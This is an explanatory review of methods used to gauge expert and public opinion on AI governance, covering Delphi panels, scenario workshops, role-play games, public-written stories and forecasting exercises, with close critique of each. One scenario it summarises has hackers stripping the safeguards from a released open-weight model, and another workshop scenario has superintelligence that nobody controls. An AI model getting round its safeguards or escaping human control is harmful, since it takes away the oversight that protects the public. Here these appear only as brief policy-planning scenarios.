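Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a stricter consensus rule in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. When the experts rated who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them, the researchers declared consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

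The European panel's answers on restricting models pass the first test, because 20 of 22 people (91%) were within one point of the median, but fail the second, because only nine (41%) chose the median itself. Even the answers on whether global governance is desirable would narrowly fail both, at 86% and 57%. Such a strict rule may not suit a panel of 29, where two or three people can decide the outcome. But "high consensus" in one Delphi doesn't necessarily mean the same as "consensus" in another. Ojanen and colleagues publish the full distributions, so readers can apply their own rule.

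### The panel on chips and computing power

Several of the European panel's questions covered compute, and the answers weren't fully consistent. In the first round, panelists ranked seven issues. "Material AI infrastructure", meaning chips, data centers, energy and water use, had the best average rank at 3.38, followed by concentration of power in a few companies at 3.52.

In another first-round question, panelists ranked five governance priorities. Regulating access to computing power and the use of data got an average rank of 3.0, the average expected from random ranking. The five averages ranged only from 2.81 to 3.14, so the panel had no clear order of priorities. The option on computing power also included data, and a panelist might care about only one of them.

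In the second round, the panel rated how important each stage of an AI system's life should be in future EU regulation. Infrastructure and computing power ranked first.

| Stage | Total score (19 people) | Average | Rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and computing power | 77 | 4.05 | 73% |
| Model development and training | 76 | 4.00 | 79% |
| Design and data collection | 75 | 3.95 | 74% |
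| Deployment and use | 73 | 3.84 | 73% |
| Social adoption | 72 | 3.79 | 58% |

Infrastructure's first place means very little, because it would have tied with training if one person had rated it a point lower. More people considered training important, but infrastructure came out ahead because nine people gave it the top score of 5, compared with six for training. The panel also disagreed most about infrastructure, as measured by the spread of scores.

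The panel was then asked directly whether the EU "should proactively regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips" needed for AI systems, instead of focusing only on how people use AI. Eleven of 19 agreed, four were neutral and four disagreed. Agreement was therefore 58%, which counts as no consensus. If one neutral person had agreed, the figure would have been 63%, which counts as "low consensus". Under the 51% rule that Vicente Oliva found in an older study, 58% would be a consensus.

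The two results are closer than they look, since 14 panelists rated infrastructure important and 11 wanted to regulate it. At least three rated it important without wanting to regulate it, probably mostly because of how the questions were worded. Panelists could give every stage a high score on the importance question, and many did. The direct question presented regulating compute as an alternative to "merely" regulating uses. A panelist who considers both necessary might agree because the sentence rejects a narrow focus on uses, or might object to the word "instead".

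Panelists may also have doubted that the EU could regulate infrastructure, which Ojanen and colleagues say might be difficult in practice. They add that such rules could quickly become obsolete if models need less computing power, a possibility that also divides CFR's experts on who will be able to build frontier AI. A panelist with these doubts could still call compute the most important stage.

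The panel supported building compute much more strongly than restricting it. Among seven proposals for reducing the concentration of power in the AI industry, the most popular was to fund more public digital infrastructure, such as computing power and shared data, which averaged 4.42 out of 5. The direct question on regulating compute averaged 3.53. More investment in key sectors such as semiconductors scored 3.58, and some panelists thought cloud computing was a more realistic goal for Europe than chips. The term "compute governance" is therefore too broad for what this panel supported, which was mostly public funding.

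Saeri and colleagues' panel rated AI infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data, among the least vulnerable to AI's risks and gave them comparatively low responsibility for dealing with those risks. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This doesn't contradict the European ranking, because a regulator can use chips as a point of control without blaming the chipmaker.

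The category also combined suppliers of data with suppliers of compute, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their responsibilities differ. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values. For example, whether someone holds infrastructure providers responsible for harms from interactions between AI systems depends on how much weight that person gives to distant causes, so more data wouldn't settle the question.

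### A second round with new people and little feedback

Ojanen and colleagues departed from ordinary Delphi practice in two ways. They let new experts join in the second round, and seven of the 19 respondents were new. They also gave the panel only general findings from the first round, not the full results.

The researchers admitted newcomers to the second round to get as many different views as possible, which they consider more important in a Policy Delphi than agreement. They limited the feedback because the first round had produced so much material, because the second round was about specific policies, and because they didn't want to push people towards a group view. The newcomers were a further reason, since they had no first-round answers to revise.

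These are fair reasons for asking new questions, but less convincing ones for withholding the full results, which the panel could have read without having to revise their answers. Vicente Oliva describes feedback as the purpose of a second round. Without it, the European study is closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi. No panelist who wanted global governance but thought it unlikely had to respond to someone who thought it likely, and nobody rated the statement twice. The gap therefore reflects what 22 people thought in the spring of 2024, before hearing any counterarguments.

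Ojanen and colleagues found no systematic differences between the scores of new and returning respondents. This is mildly reassuring, but with groups of only seven and 12 people, only a large difference would have been visible.

The rounds did help in one respect, by revealing problems with the questions while the researchers could still fix them, which a one-off survey would not have done. First-round panelists complained that the ranking questions were hard because many options seemed equally important, so the second round used ratings instead. On another first-round question, some panelists ranked the options when they were supposed to rate each one separately, and the researchers left that question out of their main results.

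Fuller feedback is feasible even with a large panel. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts histograms of the ratings, along with the written comments and summaries of them. They also filled in each person's earlier answers, so experts only had to edit the ones they wanted to change. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, which kept the work manageable and probably helped to keep them on the panel.

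### An earlier panel that ranked laws low

Stahl and colleagues' panel, also mostly European, seems at first to have had the opposite view of regulation. The researchers invited 231 people and ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020, with 41, 26 and 43 usable responses. In the first round, people listed AI's ethical problems and possible remedies. In the second, they rated 52 remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, they picked up to three priorities from the 15 highest-scoring remedies.

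No legislation ranked in the top 15, and many legal measures ranked in the bottom 15. The most popular choice in the final round was better methods for testing AI systems, with 16 votes, followed by guidelines and toolkits for developers, with 13. In Ojanen and colleagues' panel, by contrast, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Stahl and colleagues ranked the remedies by the average of the three ratings, which favors remedies that already exist. For example, a hypothetical law rated 4.5 for desirability, 3.0 for feasibility and 2.4 for probability would average 3.3. A code of conduct rated 3.5, 4.3 and 4.5 would average 4.1 and rank far above it, even though the experts want the law more. The final ballot listed only the top 15 remedies, so nobody could then vote for a law. Stahl and colleagues conclude that their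 experts did not see legislation as a priority, but their method couldn't distinguish experts who didn't want a law from those who wanted one but didn't expect to get it. The paired ratings used by Ojanen and colleagues can show this difference.

The dates of the studies also matter, because Stahl's panel finished before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and two years before ChatGPT appeared. The experts questioned in 2024 were judging an actual law and the resources for enforcing it, since the Act had just been through the European Parliament. It's impossible to say how much of the difference in results is a change of opinion, because the two studies asked different people different questions.

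Stahl and colleagues also couldn't tell whether any of their panelists had changed their minds. Their ethics approval required fully anonymous data, so they couldn't link one person's answers across rounds. Ojanen and colleagues could identify returning respondents because their panelists were anonymous to each other but not to the researchers.

Stahl and colleagues hoped for consensus but found little. Ojanen and colleagues found more agreement, or at least neutrality, than they had expected in a study designed to look for disagreement, probably in part because of the rules for counting agreement.

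Two European panels that asked different questions are not enough to establish a trend in what experts want from AI law, and few other Delphi studies could settle the matter. Ojanen and colleagues write that very few, if any, have dealt with AI governance and its specific mechanisms, citing *The future of artificial intelligence* (2025), a review by Alon, Haidar and colleagues of recent Delphi studies. Most Delphi studies on AI concern single sectors such as health care, education or manufacturing.

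### Panels made of language models

Delphi studies are slow, and busy experts drop out. Some researchers have therefore replaced the panel with language models. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a model plays every role, including that of the mediator who compiles the feedback. Each simulated expert gets a persona, and its estimate in a given round follows this scheme:

estimate of expert j in round r = M(Q, E, persona j, F from round r − 1)

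Here M is the language model, Q is the quantity to estimate, E is the available evidence and F is the anonymized feedback, which is empty in the first round. Each persona gives a number, a plausible range and reasons. Once someone has specified the problem, a run needs no further human input.

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) applied a similar design to the future of generative AI, with one agent as organizer and others as experts. Its researchers wanted to test a procedure that might one day make complex long-term forecasts possible without access to human experts. They don't claim that language models match such experts.

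Anonymous rounds are valuable mainly because the panelists start with different knowledge. Twenty personas running on one model draw on the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people. The problem is worse for policy, because a simulated Commission official can produce plausible opinions about the AI Office but has never had to enforce a law with too few staff. Its ratings of what is desirable also give a government no evidence of what anyone wants.

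Language models look more useful as assistants to the organizer. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes combining people and AI, partly because facilitators of large panels must condense many comments, and their framing can influence what panelists think their colleagues said. A model's summary can also distort the panel's views in this way. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarize their experts' comments, checked the results themselves, and gave the panel the original comments too, so that anyone who distrusted a summary could read them. Ojanen and colleagues gave the volume of comments as a reason for limiting their feedback, and the same approach might have solved that problem.

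## Scenario workshops, simulation games and scenarios written by the public

Delphi panelists usually rate developments one at a time, so their answers don't show how several developments might combine. For example, an export ban might work well while AI progress is slow but badly if one company suddenly pulls ahead. Scenario methods deal with such combinations by having participants read, act out or write a story about a possible future and consider what governments and companies could do in it.

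### From a list of drivers to a story

Most teams start by listing drivers, the things that could shape the future they are studying, such as chip supply, public opinion or relations between the US and China. They pick the drivers that are both important and uncertain, combine the possible states of those drivers, and remove combinations that don't make sense. Then they write a story for each remaining combination.

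The simplest way to build scenarios is to cross two drivers with two states each, which gives four futures. CFR built its futures for 2035 this way. Respondents can take in four futures quickly, but the team has to ignore every other driver or make assumptions about it. CFR's two drivers don't specify how fast AI improves, so two people who both call "Regulated Bipolarity" stabilizing may be picturing very different technology.

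Morphological analysis can handle more drivers. The team gives each driver a few possible states and lists every combination, so nine drivers with two states each produce 512 (2⁹) combinations. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank unrelated to CFR, used this method for a set of scenarios on advanced AI that it published in 2025.

CFG's staff began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research, and cut them to nine. They removed "upstream" parameters, which mattered mainly through their influence on others. Public backlash, for example, would mainly affect whether companies keep building larger models and whether countries agree on a treaty. They also removed "downstream" parameters, which mostly followed from others, such as job losses, which depend on how autonomous AI becomes.

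CFG also dropped two parameters about chips because it considered them upstream: an end to the chip shortage, and a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan that cuts off supply. This makes sense for a team that wants nine distinct building blocks, but it is less helpful to an official who works on export controls, which act on chip supply. Some of the definitions still include compute. For example, CFG counts an international safety agreement only if it is binding, covers at least 20 countries or regions including the US, the EU and China, and restricts the development of models above some threshold of compute, risk or capability.

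### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

CFG then discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and describes four of the rules it used. One rule removed every future in which the US and China race for AI supremacy even though AI can't yet speed up AI research, because CFG doubts that governments would start such a race without that prospect. This assumption about how governments behave eliminates a quarter of the combinations.

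CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did this because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and to keep the number of scenarios manageable, and that the excluded futures aren't unlikely. The harm powerful open models cause in CFG's scenarios is therefore not evidence that they would cause harm in reality.

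A third rule excluded futures that combined a front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no safety agreement. The first two conditions seem to contradict each other, because CFG defines a front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors and a narrow lead as less than a year. Both can hold if the front-runner is Chinese, since the leading American developer is then less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule therefore excludes futures in which China is far ahead and there is no safety agreement.

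Applied together, the four rules would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG reduced these to about ten storylines by grouping similar ones and deciding which were essential. This roughly 20-fold reduction depended on the team's judgment, so another team could start with the same nine parameters and end up with different storylines.

CFG says that it does not present its procedure as a "universally replicable method" and that the approach may not be practical for other studies. It published the parameters it kept and its reasons for dropping the others, so readers can at least dispute particular cuts.

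Twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the group independent of commercial interests. The comments substantially changed at least one scenario. In the first draft of "Arms Race", state-backed competition led to acute conflict, but some commenters suggested a long standoff, so the published version includes both endings.

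The final set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG arranges them for readers along just two axes: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems.

In one ending, "Decentralised mayhem", a company releases a capable open-weight model in late 2027 with safeguards against misuse. A research collective breaks the safeguards within weeks, and hackers start using the uncensored versions. In 2028 the US, the EU and China pass laws against openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but by then nobody can take the released models back. A regulator can learn from this story that a compute threshold for open publication is of little use if it comes into force after the first dangerous release. That lesson holds however likely the story is, though the odds should affect how much effort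 a government puts into acting on it.

CFG considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it. Each scenario's likelihood would have been low. If the nine parameters were independent and each had a 70% chance of taking the value in the scenario, the chance of all nine doing so would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%. Each scenario also adds specific dates and events, which make it easier to imagine but less likely to come true as written.

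The graphs accompanying the scenarios show the compute used in each year's largest training run, which initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5 in the fastest. CFG chose these rates to fit the stories, so presenting a curve as a forecast in a policy paper is a misuse of it.

### A workshop with Canadian officials

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, together with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them.

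Participants received a background paper in advance. It combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 scenarios. The organizers picked five, mostly extreme ones, because extreme scenarios are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability in nearly all kinds of thinking.

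The workshop split two of the scenarios according to who controls the superintelligence, which made seven discussions.

| Scenario for 2030 | Some of the measures discussed |
|---|---|
| AI stalls but its use spreads | Sharing information between security services and companies; assessing effects on jobs |
| AI comes close to human level | Licences for developing and deploying AI; incident reports modeled on aviation |
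| Rival companies control superintelligence | Antitrust action; advance agreements on nationalization |
| Two rival states control superintelligence | Export controls; information sharing between the rivals |
| Only the US has superintelligence | New international bodies; sanctions on the owner |
| Only China has superintelligence | Pressure from allied countries for safe terms of use |
| Nobody controls superintelligence | International agreements with verification; "kill switches" |

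Participants singled out export controls as a main recommendation only in the scenario with two rival states. They generally agreed that such controls would be "necessary but need to be positioned carefully" to avoid worsening tensions. This is some evidence of how security officials think about chips and other AI technology in an arms race, but it doesn't show that they favor the controls now in force. The participants didn't vote, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota mostly refer to "some" or "multiple" participants, so the table lists ideas but doesn't measure support for them.

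Participants' loyalties strongly influenced how they judged the two scenarios with a single superintelligence. They saw possible benefits as well as a risk of nuclear war when the US had it, but no benefits when China had it, which some called "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several described the US as Canada's ally and said American values would reduce the danger. Participants in a similar workshop in Beijing would probably have judged the two cases very differently.

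Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The choice of scenarios made such a conclusion likely, because people who spend a day discussing superintelligence will probably make recommendations about it. The published version of the background material also already suggests policy responses to each scenario.

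The report also argues for preparing on the separate ground that ignoring superintelligence would be irresponsible even if it had only a 5% chance of arriving in five years. That is reasonable, but the workshop couldn't show that the chance is as high as 5%. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 could accept every story and still have other priorities.

The workshop may have been more useful to its participants than as a source of findings. In the closing session, several of them said it was the first time that people with such different backgrounds had come together to discuss these topics. One said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks".

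### Playing presidents and chief executives

Workshop participants can easily agree on a sensible treaty when none of them has a reason to break it, but in a role-play game some players do. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe a game about AI that they had tested at more than 30 events, each with three to 70 participants.

In the early, loosely structured version, players chose roles such as president, general or head of a technology company. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated and then took private and public actions, such as regulating a product, taxing a company, recruiting researchers or spying on a rival. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator, and described the new state of the world before the next turn.

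Players were supposed to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. At the end, the facilitator revealed any secrets, and the players could object to how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

A later version had fixed roles for eight players. Four played the president and defense minister of the US and of China, and four played the chief executive and head of the AI lab at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and at the Chinese company Tencent. It also had a "technology tree", a chart of which inventions must come before others. Players assigned their limited research talent to projects and rolled dice to see whether the research succeeded.

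The case for role-play rests partly on experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, which Avin and colleagues cite. People who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. But those researchers could compare the predictions with actual decisions, which nobody can yet do for a game about superpowers and advanced AI in the 2030s.

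### What players did about regulation and chips

The game became *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so it has to choose what to focus on.

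According to the three facilitators, governments in the game usually reacted late, after the latest AI products had already caused problems. They often worked on misinformation or data rules while companies were close to radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

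Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare, and players often broke them. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was harder when the parties had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

Compute became highly contentious in most games. In about a third of the more recent ones, it was the main reason China acted against Taiwan, which led the Chinese military to seize the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. The seizures set back American companies and sometimes helped China, if it could get the factories running again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that disruptions to the chip supply tend to slow AI progress without stopping it, and that they create instability and mistrust.

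Some of these findings are more informative than others, because some come from the players and others from the facilitator. When China blockades Taiwan in a game, the facilitator decides how much American research slows down. The conclusion that chip disruptions slow AI without stopping it therefore mostly reflects what the facilitators already believed about the industry.

Governments' slowness is also partly a result of the game's design, in which companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflects newer research on how to govern advanced AI, but the summary excludes all games that used it. The facilitators report that government teams struggled to come up with inventive rules, but these players had to invent the rules themselves in a few minutes. A comparison with the excluded games would show whether a ready-made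 set of policies helps.

The players' own choices are better evidence. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of delaying for safety reasons. No team took it, even though many players knew about AI risks and had spoken about safety during the game. This is notable, although real executives would face lawsuits, regulators and their own consciences, and a game has a last turn and conditions for winning, which encourage players to gamble.

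Players' politics probably influenced the results too. The facilitators report that when a Republican replaced a Democratic US president in the games' elections, this usually damaged trust and agreements, while China acted fairly rationally and consistently to reduce risk. At least 21 of the games took place in the UK and only seven in the US. The participants were mostly people interested in AI risk, and even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. The results are better evidence of how such people imagine Republican presidents and Chinese leaders than of how those leaders would behave.

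The games are also poorly documented. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the summary relies largely on the memories of three people who, as they acknowledge, helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. Each of the three made a separate list before they compared notes in a discussion led by a fourth author, who didn't run games. The separate lists were a useful precaution, but the three had been exchanging experiences for years.

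### Stories by people outside the field

All the exercises described so far relied on experts, officials or people with an unusual interest in AI. In *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), residents of EU countries wrote their own scenarios about how generative AI, which produces text, images or video, might affect the news.

The researchers recruited 156 people through an online survey panel: 52 news consumers, 52 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 52 information technology workers. Each wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future in their own society, with a character from their own group. Each participant received £11, plus another £2 if their story was among the best 10%.

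The researchers removed 20 stories that were off topic. They removed another 17 that showed at least two of four signs that a language model might have written them: a high score from an AI detector, fast writing, fast reading of the instructions, and a style that resembled ChatGPT's. That left 119 stories. About 70% of the remaining writers had a university degree and almost 90% were white, so the study included people whom expert panels leave out but was far from a cross-section of the EU.

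The researchers sorted the impacts into ten themes, including jobs, politics, media quality and well-being. Nearly every story involved worse journalism, and many involved job losses or fake news. The instructions asked for "risks or negative impacts", so the stories don't show that Europeans are pessimistic about AI.

In a later study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), 106 people in the US could write about desirable or undesirable effects of personal chatbots, and they described many of both. They also explained why these effects mattered to them, which is helpful for policy because two people can fear the same outcome for different reasons.

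The European writers also had ideas about regulation, which depended on how the researchers asked. Some stories mentioned new laws or lawsuits. The writers suggested independent oversight, limits on who may use AI and limits on where companies may use it only when the researchers asked them afterwards what could reduce the harm and who should be responsible. Protest movements appeared in the stories but not in the answers to that question. Perhaps a plot needs people who do something, while a direct question about responsibility makes people think of institutions. A study that used only stories or only direct questions would have missed some of the proposals.

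The writers worked alone and heard no counterarguments, unlike members of a citizens' assembly. Their proposals are first thoughts. They are useful for finding options that experts have overlooked, but not for measuring how many people support those options.

### The same story with and without a rule

A story can also help to test a rule if people read one version with the rule and one without it. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) did this with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content, among other things.

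They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write the stories, based on 50 kinds of harm that Kieslich and colleagues had found in the Europeans' scenarios. The model wrote three stories about each harm, set in the US in 2029. It was then given the text of Article 50 and rewrote each story as if the law were in force. After checking the results, the researchers dropped 11 kinds of harm and kept 117 pairs of stories.

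The list of harms from human writers was necessary. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the general theme of well-being, nine of its ten stories involved mental harm and none involved physical harm, although the European writers had imagined both. Without such guidance, a language model may repeat the same few ideas, which is another reason for caution about the simulated Delphi panels.

A group of 234 people then read both versions and rated how severe the harm was, how plausible the story was, how many people the harm affected and whether it fell mainly on vulnerable groups. They thought the law would reduce harms to jobs and well-being but do little about harms to social cohesion and security.

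The last result makes sense, since a label on a fake video won't stop a hacker or reconcile hostile groups. But the ratings measure how much better the second story sounds, and how well the law works in that story depends on what GPT-4 wrote. If that text took for granted that companies obey the law and readers notice the labels, the raters could only react to that assumption. The stories are also set in the US, where an EU law would work differently because the courts and regulators are different. Ratings of a third version, rewritten under an irrelevant law, would help show how much of the improvement comes from asking the model to revise a sad story.

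Barnett and colleagues recommend the method as a cheap first step before experiments or pilot projects. It suits that purpose well, because if even a hopeful story doesn't show how a rule would reduce a harm, the people drafting the rule should probably reconsider it.

### Choosing among two billion packages of rules

Governments usually have to choose among many possible rules, and combinations of them, with a limited budget. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using proposals from an earlier study, in which lay people read stories about AI harms and suggested who should do what about them. Each proposal pairs a stakeholder with an action, for example "news publishers should label content generated with the assistance of AI".

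For one harm, political manipulation, there were 31 such pairs. A government can adopt or reject each one, which gives 2³¹ packages, or just over two billion. To compare packages, Barnett and colleagues use the formula

score = α × M − β × C + γ × D

Here M is the expected reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is how much lay people want the actions. The weights α, β and γ set how much each of these counts.

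To estimate M, a language model rewrites three stories as if the package were in force. A model adjusted to match human ratings then scores the old and new versions from 1 to 5 on severity and on the number of people affected. The drop in the severity score has a weight of 65%, and the drop in the score for the number affected has a weight of 35%. If severity falls from 4 to 3 and the number affected from 4 to 3.5, the reduction is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83. M is the average reduction over the three stories.

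Lay people rated each action's priority from 1 to 3 and their agreement with it from 1 to 7, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. The researchers also estimated each action's cost from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and gave a 4 to any action that at least one of them considered legally or technically infeasible. The table gives four examples.

| Who should act | Action | Cost | Lay score (maximum 21) |
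|---|---|---|---|
| News publishers | Be transparent about any use of AI in stories | 1 | 19.74 |
| Schools | Strengthen digital literacy and critical thinking | 3 | 18.04 |
| Social media companies | Give users more control over their newsfeeds | 1.75 | 14.66 |
| Government | Take legal action against news organizations that spread fake news | 4 | 13.92 |

On average, lay people rated their agreement with the last action at 5.8 out of 7. At least one researcher thought it couldn't be done, probably because of American free-speech law. An ordinary poll would have recorded only the public's support.

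Two billion packages are too many to score this way, so a genetic algorithm searches for good ones. It scores some packages, keeps those with high scores, combines and alters them, and repeats. With equal weights, it selected only a few cheap and popular actions, but it selected many different ones when harm reduction had the most weight.

The best package therefore depends heavily on the weights, and choosing them is a political decision. Barnett and colleagues want policymakers to make that decision openly and offer the results as a starting point for discussion. The cost estimates are also worth rechecking, because the researchers agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

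M is the weakest part, because language models both write the stories and rate them. The researchers discarded a package if its stories seemed implausible, but this happened in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Either nearly all the stories were believable, or the model's ratings were too lenient. Barnett and colleagues stress that M measures perceived, not actual, harm reduction, so a government would still need real-world evidence before adopting a package.

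### Would another team tell the same stories?

Repeating a scenario exercise with different people is the most direct test of its reliability. The CFG and CIGI exercises both vary the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers, and both include a dangerous race between the US and China. These similarities are weak evidence that the scenarios describe the right futures to worry about, because the two exercises were not independent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were among the 20 experts who commented on CFG's drafts, and their own CIGI report cites CFG's scenarios.

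Foresight for technology governance also lacks standardized frameworks, and practical needs often shape it more than method does, according to a literature review by Neels that CFG cites. A better test would be to give two separate teams the same list of drivers and compare the stories they produce. Researchers can also break a scenario into dated forecast questions, which is easier when the team has defined its terms as precisely as CFG did.

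Most players of the early AI game said they would like to play again, but their enjoyment doesn't show that scenarios improve decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a forthcoming evaluation of how their game affects players, but for now they report mainly its effect on themselves. After 43 games, the facilitators had become much more worried about a military conflict over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. Participants in the Canadian workshop, by contrast, had seen no benefits in a future where only China has superintelligence.

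The facilitators may have learned something about how races escalate. But they had also watched dozens of simulated crises in a game they designed, and seeing an outcome often can by itself make it feel more likely.

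## Forecasts of government action and how they are scored

Unlike most scenario exercises, forecasts assign probabilities to events, so they can be scored afterwards. Scoring forecasts about AI rules is hard because governments rarely do exactly what a question describes, and few of the events have had time to happen.

### Eleven people in a three-hour workshop

In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a workshop on whether the US government will build advanced AI itself. Their think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used the IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) protocol, a relative of the Delphi method.

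The organizers defined "advanced AI" as a system that makes the research of leading AI teams ten times faster. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start or stop developing the system and acquired the finished model. Regulating the developer or taking a copy of the model afterwards wasn't enough. The organizers asked participants to assume that such a system is first developed in the US by the end of 2035, and to estimate how likely it was that a government-led project had built it. The answers therefore don't show whether participants expected the system to exist by then.

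IAPS listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of AI companies.

After some training in giving probabilities, each participant privately entered a first forecast with reasons. They then saw everyone's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data and discussed their disagreements aloud with a facilitator. Finally, each person gave a new forecast, and IAPS took the average. Unlike a classic Delphi, the IDEA protocol lets participants talk to each other, but they don't have to agree because the group's answer is the average.

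The average was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, which fits the total apart from rounding:

(6 × 28 + 5 × 40) / 11 ≈ 33.5

With nine experts and two forecasters, the same group averages would have given about 38%.

Each participant also gave a 90% interval. A one-off event either happens or doesn't, so no range of probabilities can contain the outcome. IAPS therefore asked for the range in which the forecast of an ideal superforecaster with all the available information would probably fall. The lower ends averaged 11% and the upper ends 61%. These figures describe how unsure participants were of their own forecasts, not how much they disagreed with each other.

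The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. Government-led projects had produced 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past AI developments, so a forecaster's starting estimate depends on which group advanced AI seems to belong to. A tool that weighted all five groups equally put the probability at 59%. Eight participants raised their forecasts because of the data, but the participants' overall forecast stayed far below 59%. Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government could organize a project.

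Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the workshop changed few minds, partly because the first forecasts predicted the final ones so well (an R² of 0.9, where 1 means that a straight line fits perfectly). A high R² isn't enough to establish this, because R² would have been 1 even if everyone had added 20 points to their first forecast. But they also report that the changes were fairly small on average, and that the intervals were as wide at the end as at the beginning.

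### Adding up the routes

The participants also gave a probability for each of five routes to a government-led project.

| Route | What happens | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
| Government lab | One government lab carries out the whole project | 4% |
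| Nationalization | A private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |
| Any of these | | 34% |

The probabilities can be added because every government-led project must take exactly one of the routes. The organizers can also use the sum to check each participant's answers for consistency. For seven of the 11 participants, the five answers added up exactly to the overall forecast. Three were off by one percentage point and one by eight.

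The probability given to each route depends partly on how broadly IAPS defined it. Two participants pointed out that a consortium could be almost any combination of labs. Nationalization counted only if the government took over during the project. If the government nationalized a company before the project began, the route was classed as a "government lab", and if it did so after the model was finished, the project didn't count as government-led. The group's 4% for nationalization is therefore not an estimate of the overall chance that the US nationalizes an AI company.

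Another question was whether the military or an intelligence agency would control the project, assuming there was one. The average was 46%. Multiplying the two averages gives the rough chance that a military or intelligence project builds the first such system, still assuming that someone in the US does so by 2035:

0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16

Several participants at first overlooked that the question assumed a government-led project, so their early answers were invalid. They could correct those answers in the workshop, but the mistake might have gone unnoticed in an online survey.

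### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people every month what they believe about AI's future and why. The panel includes experts such as computer scientists, economists and people from industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute summarizes both the forecasts and the explanations.

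For some questions, respondents give separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* disputes how the institute interpreted answers about these scenarios.

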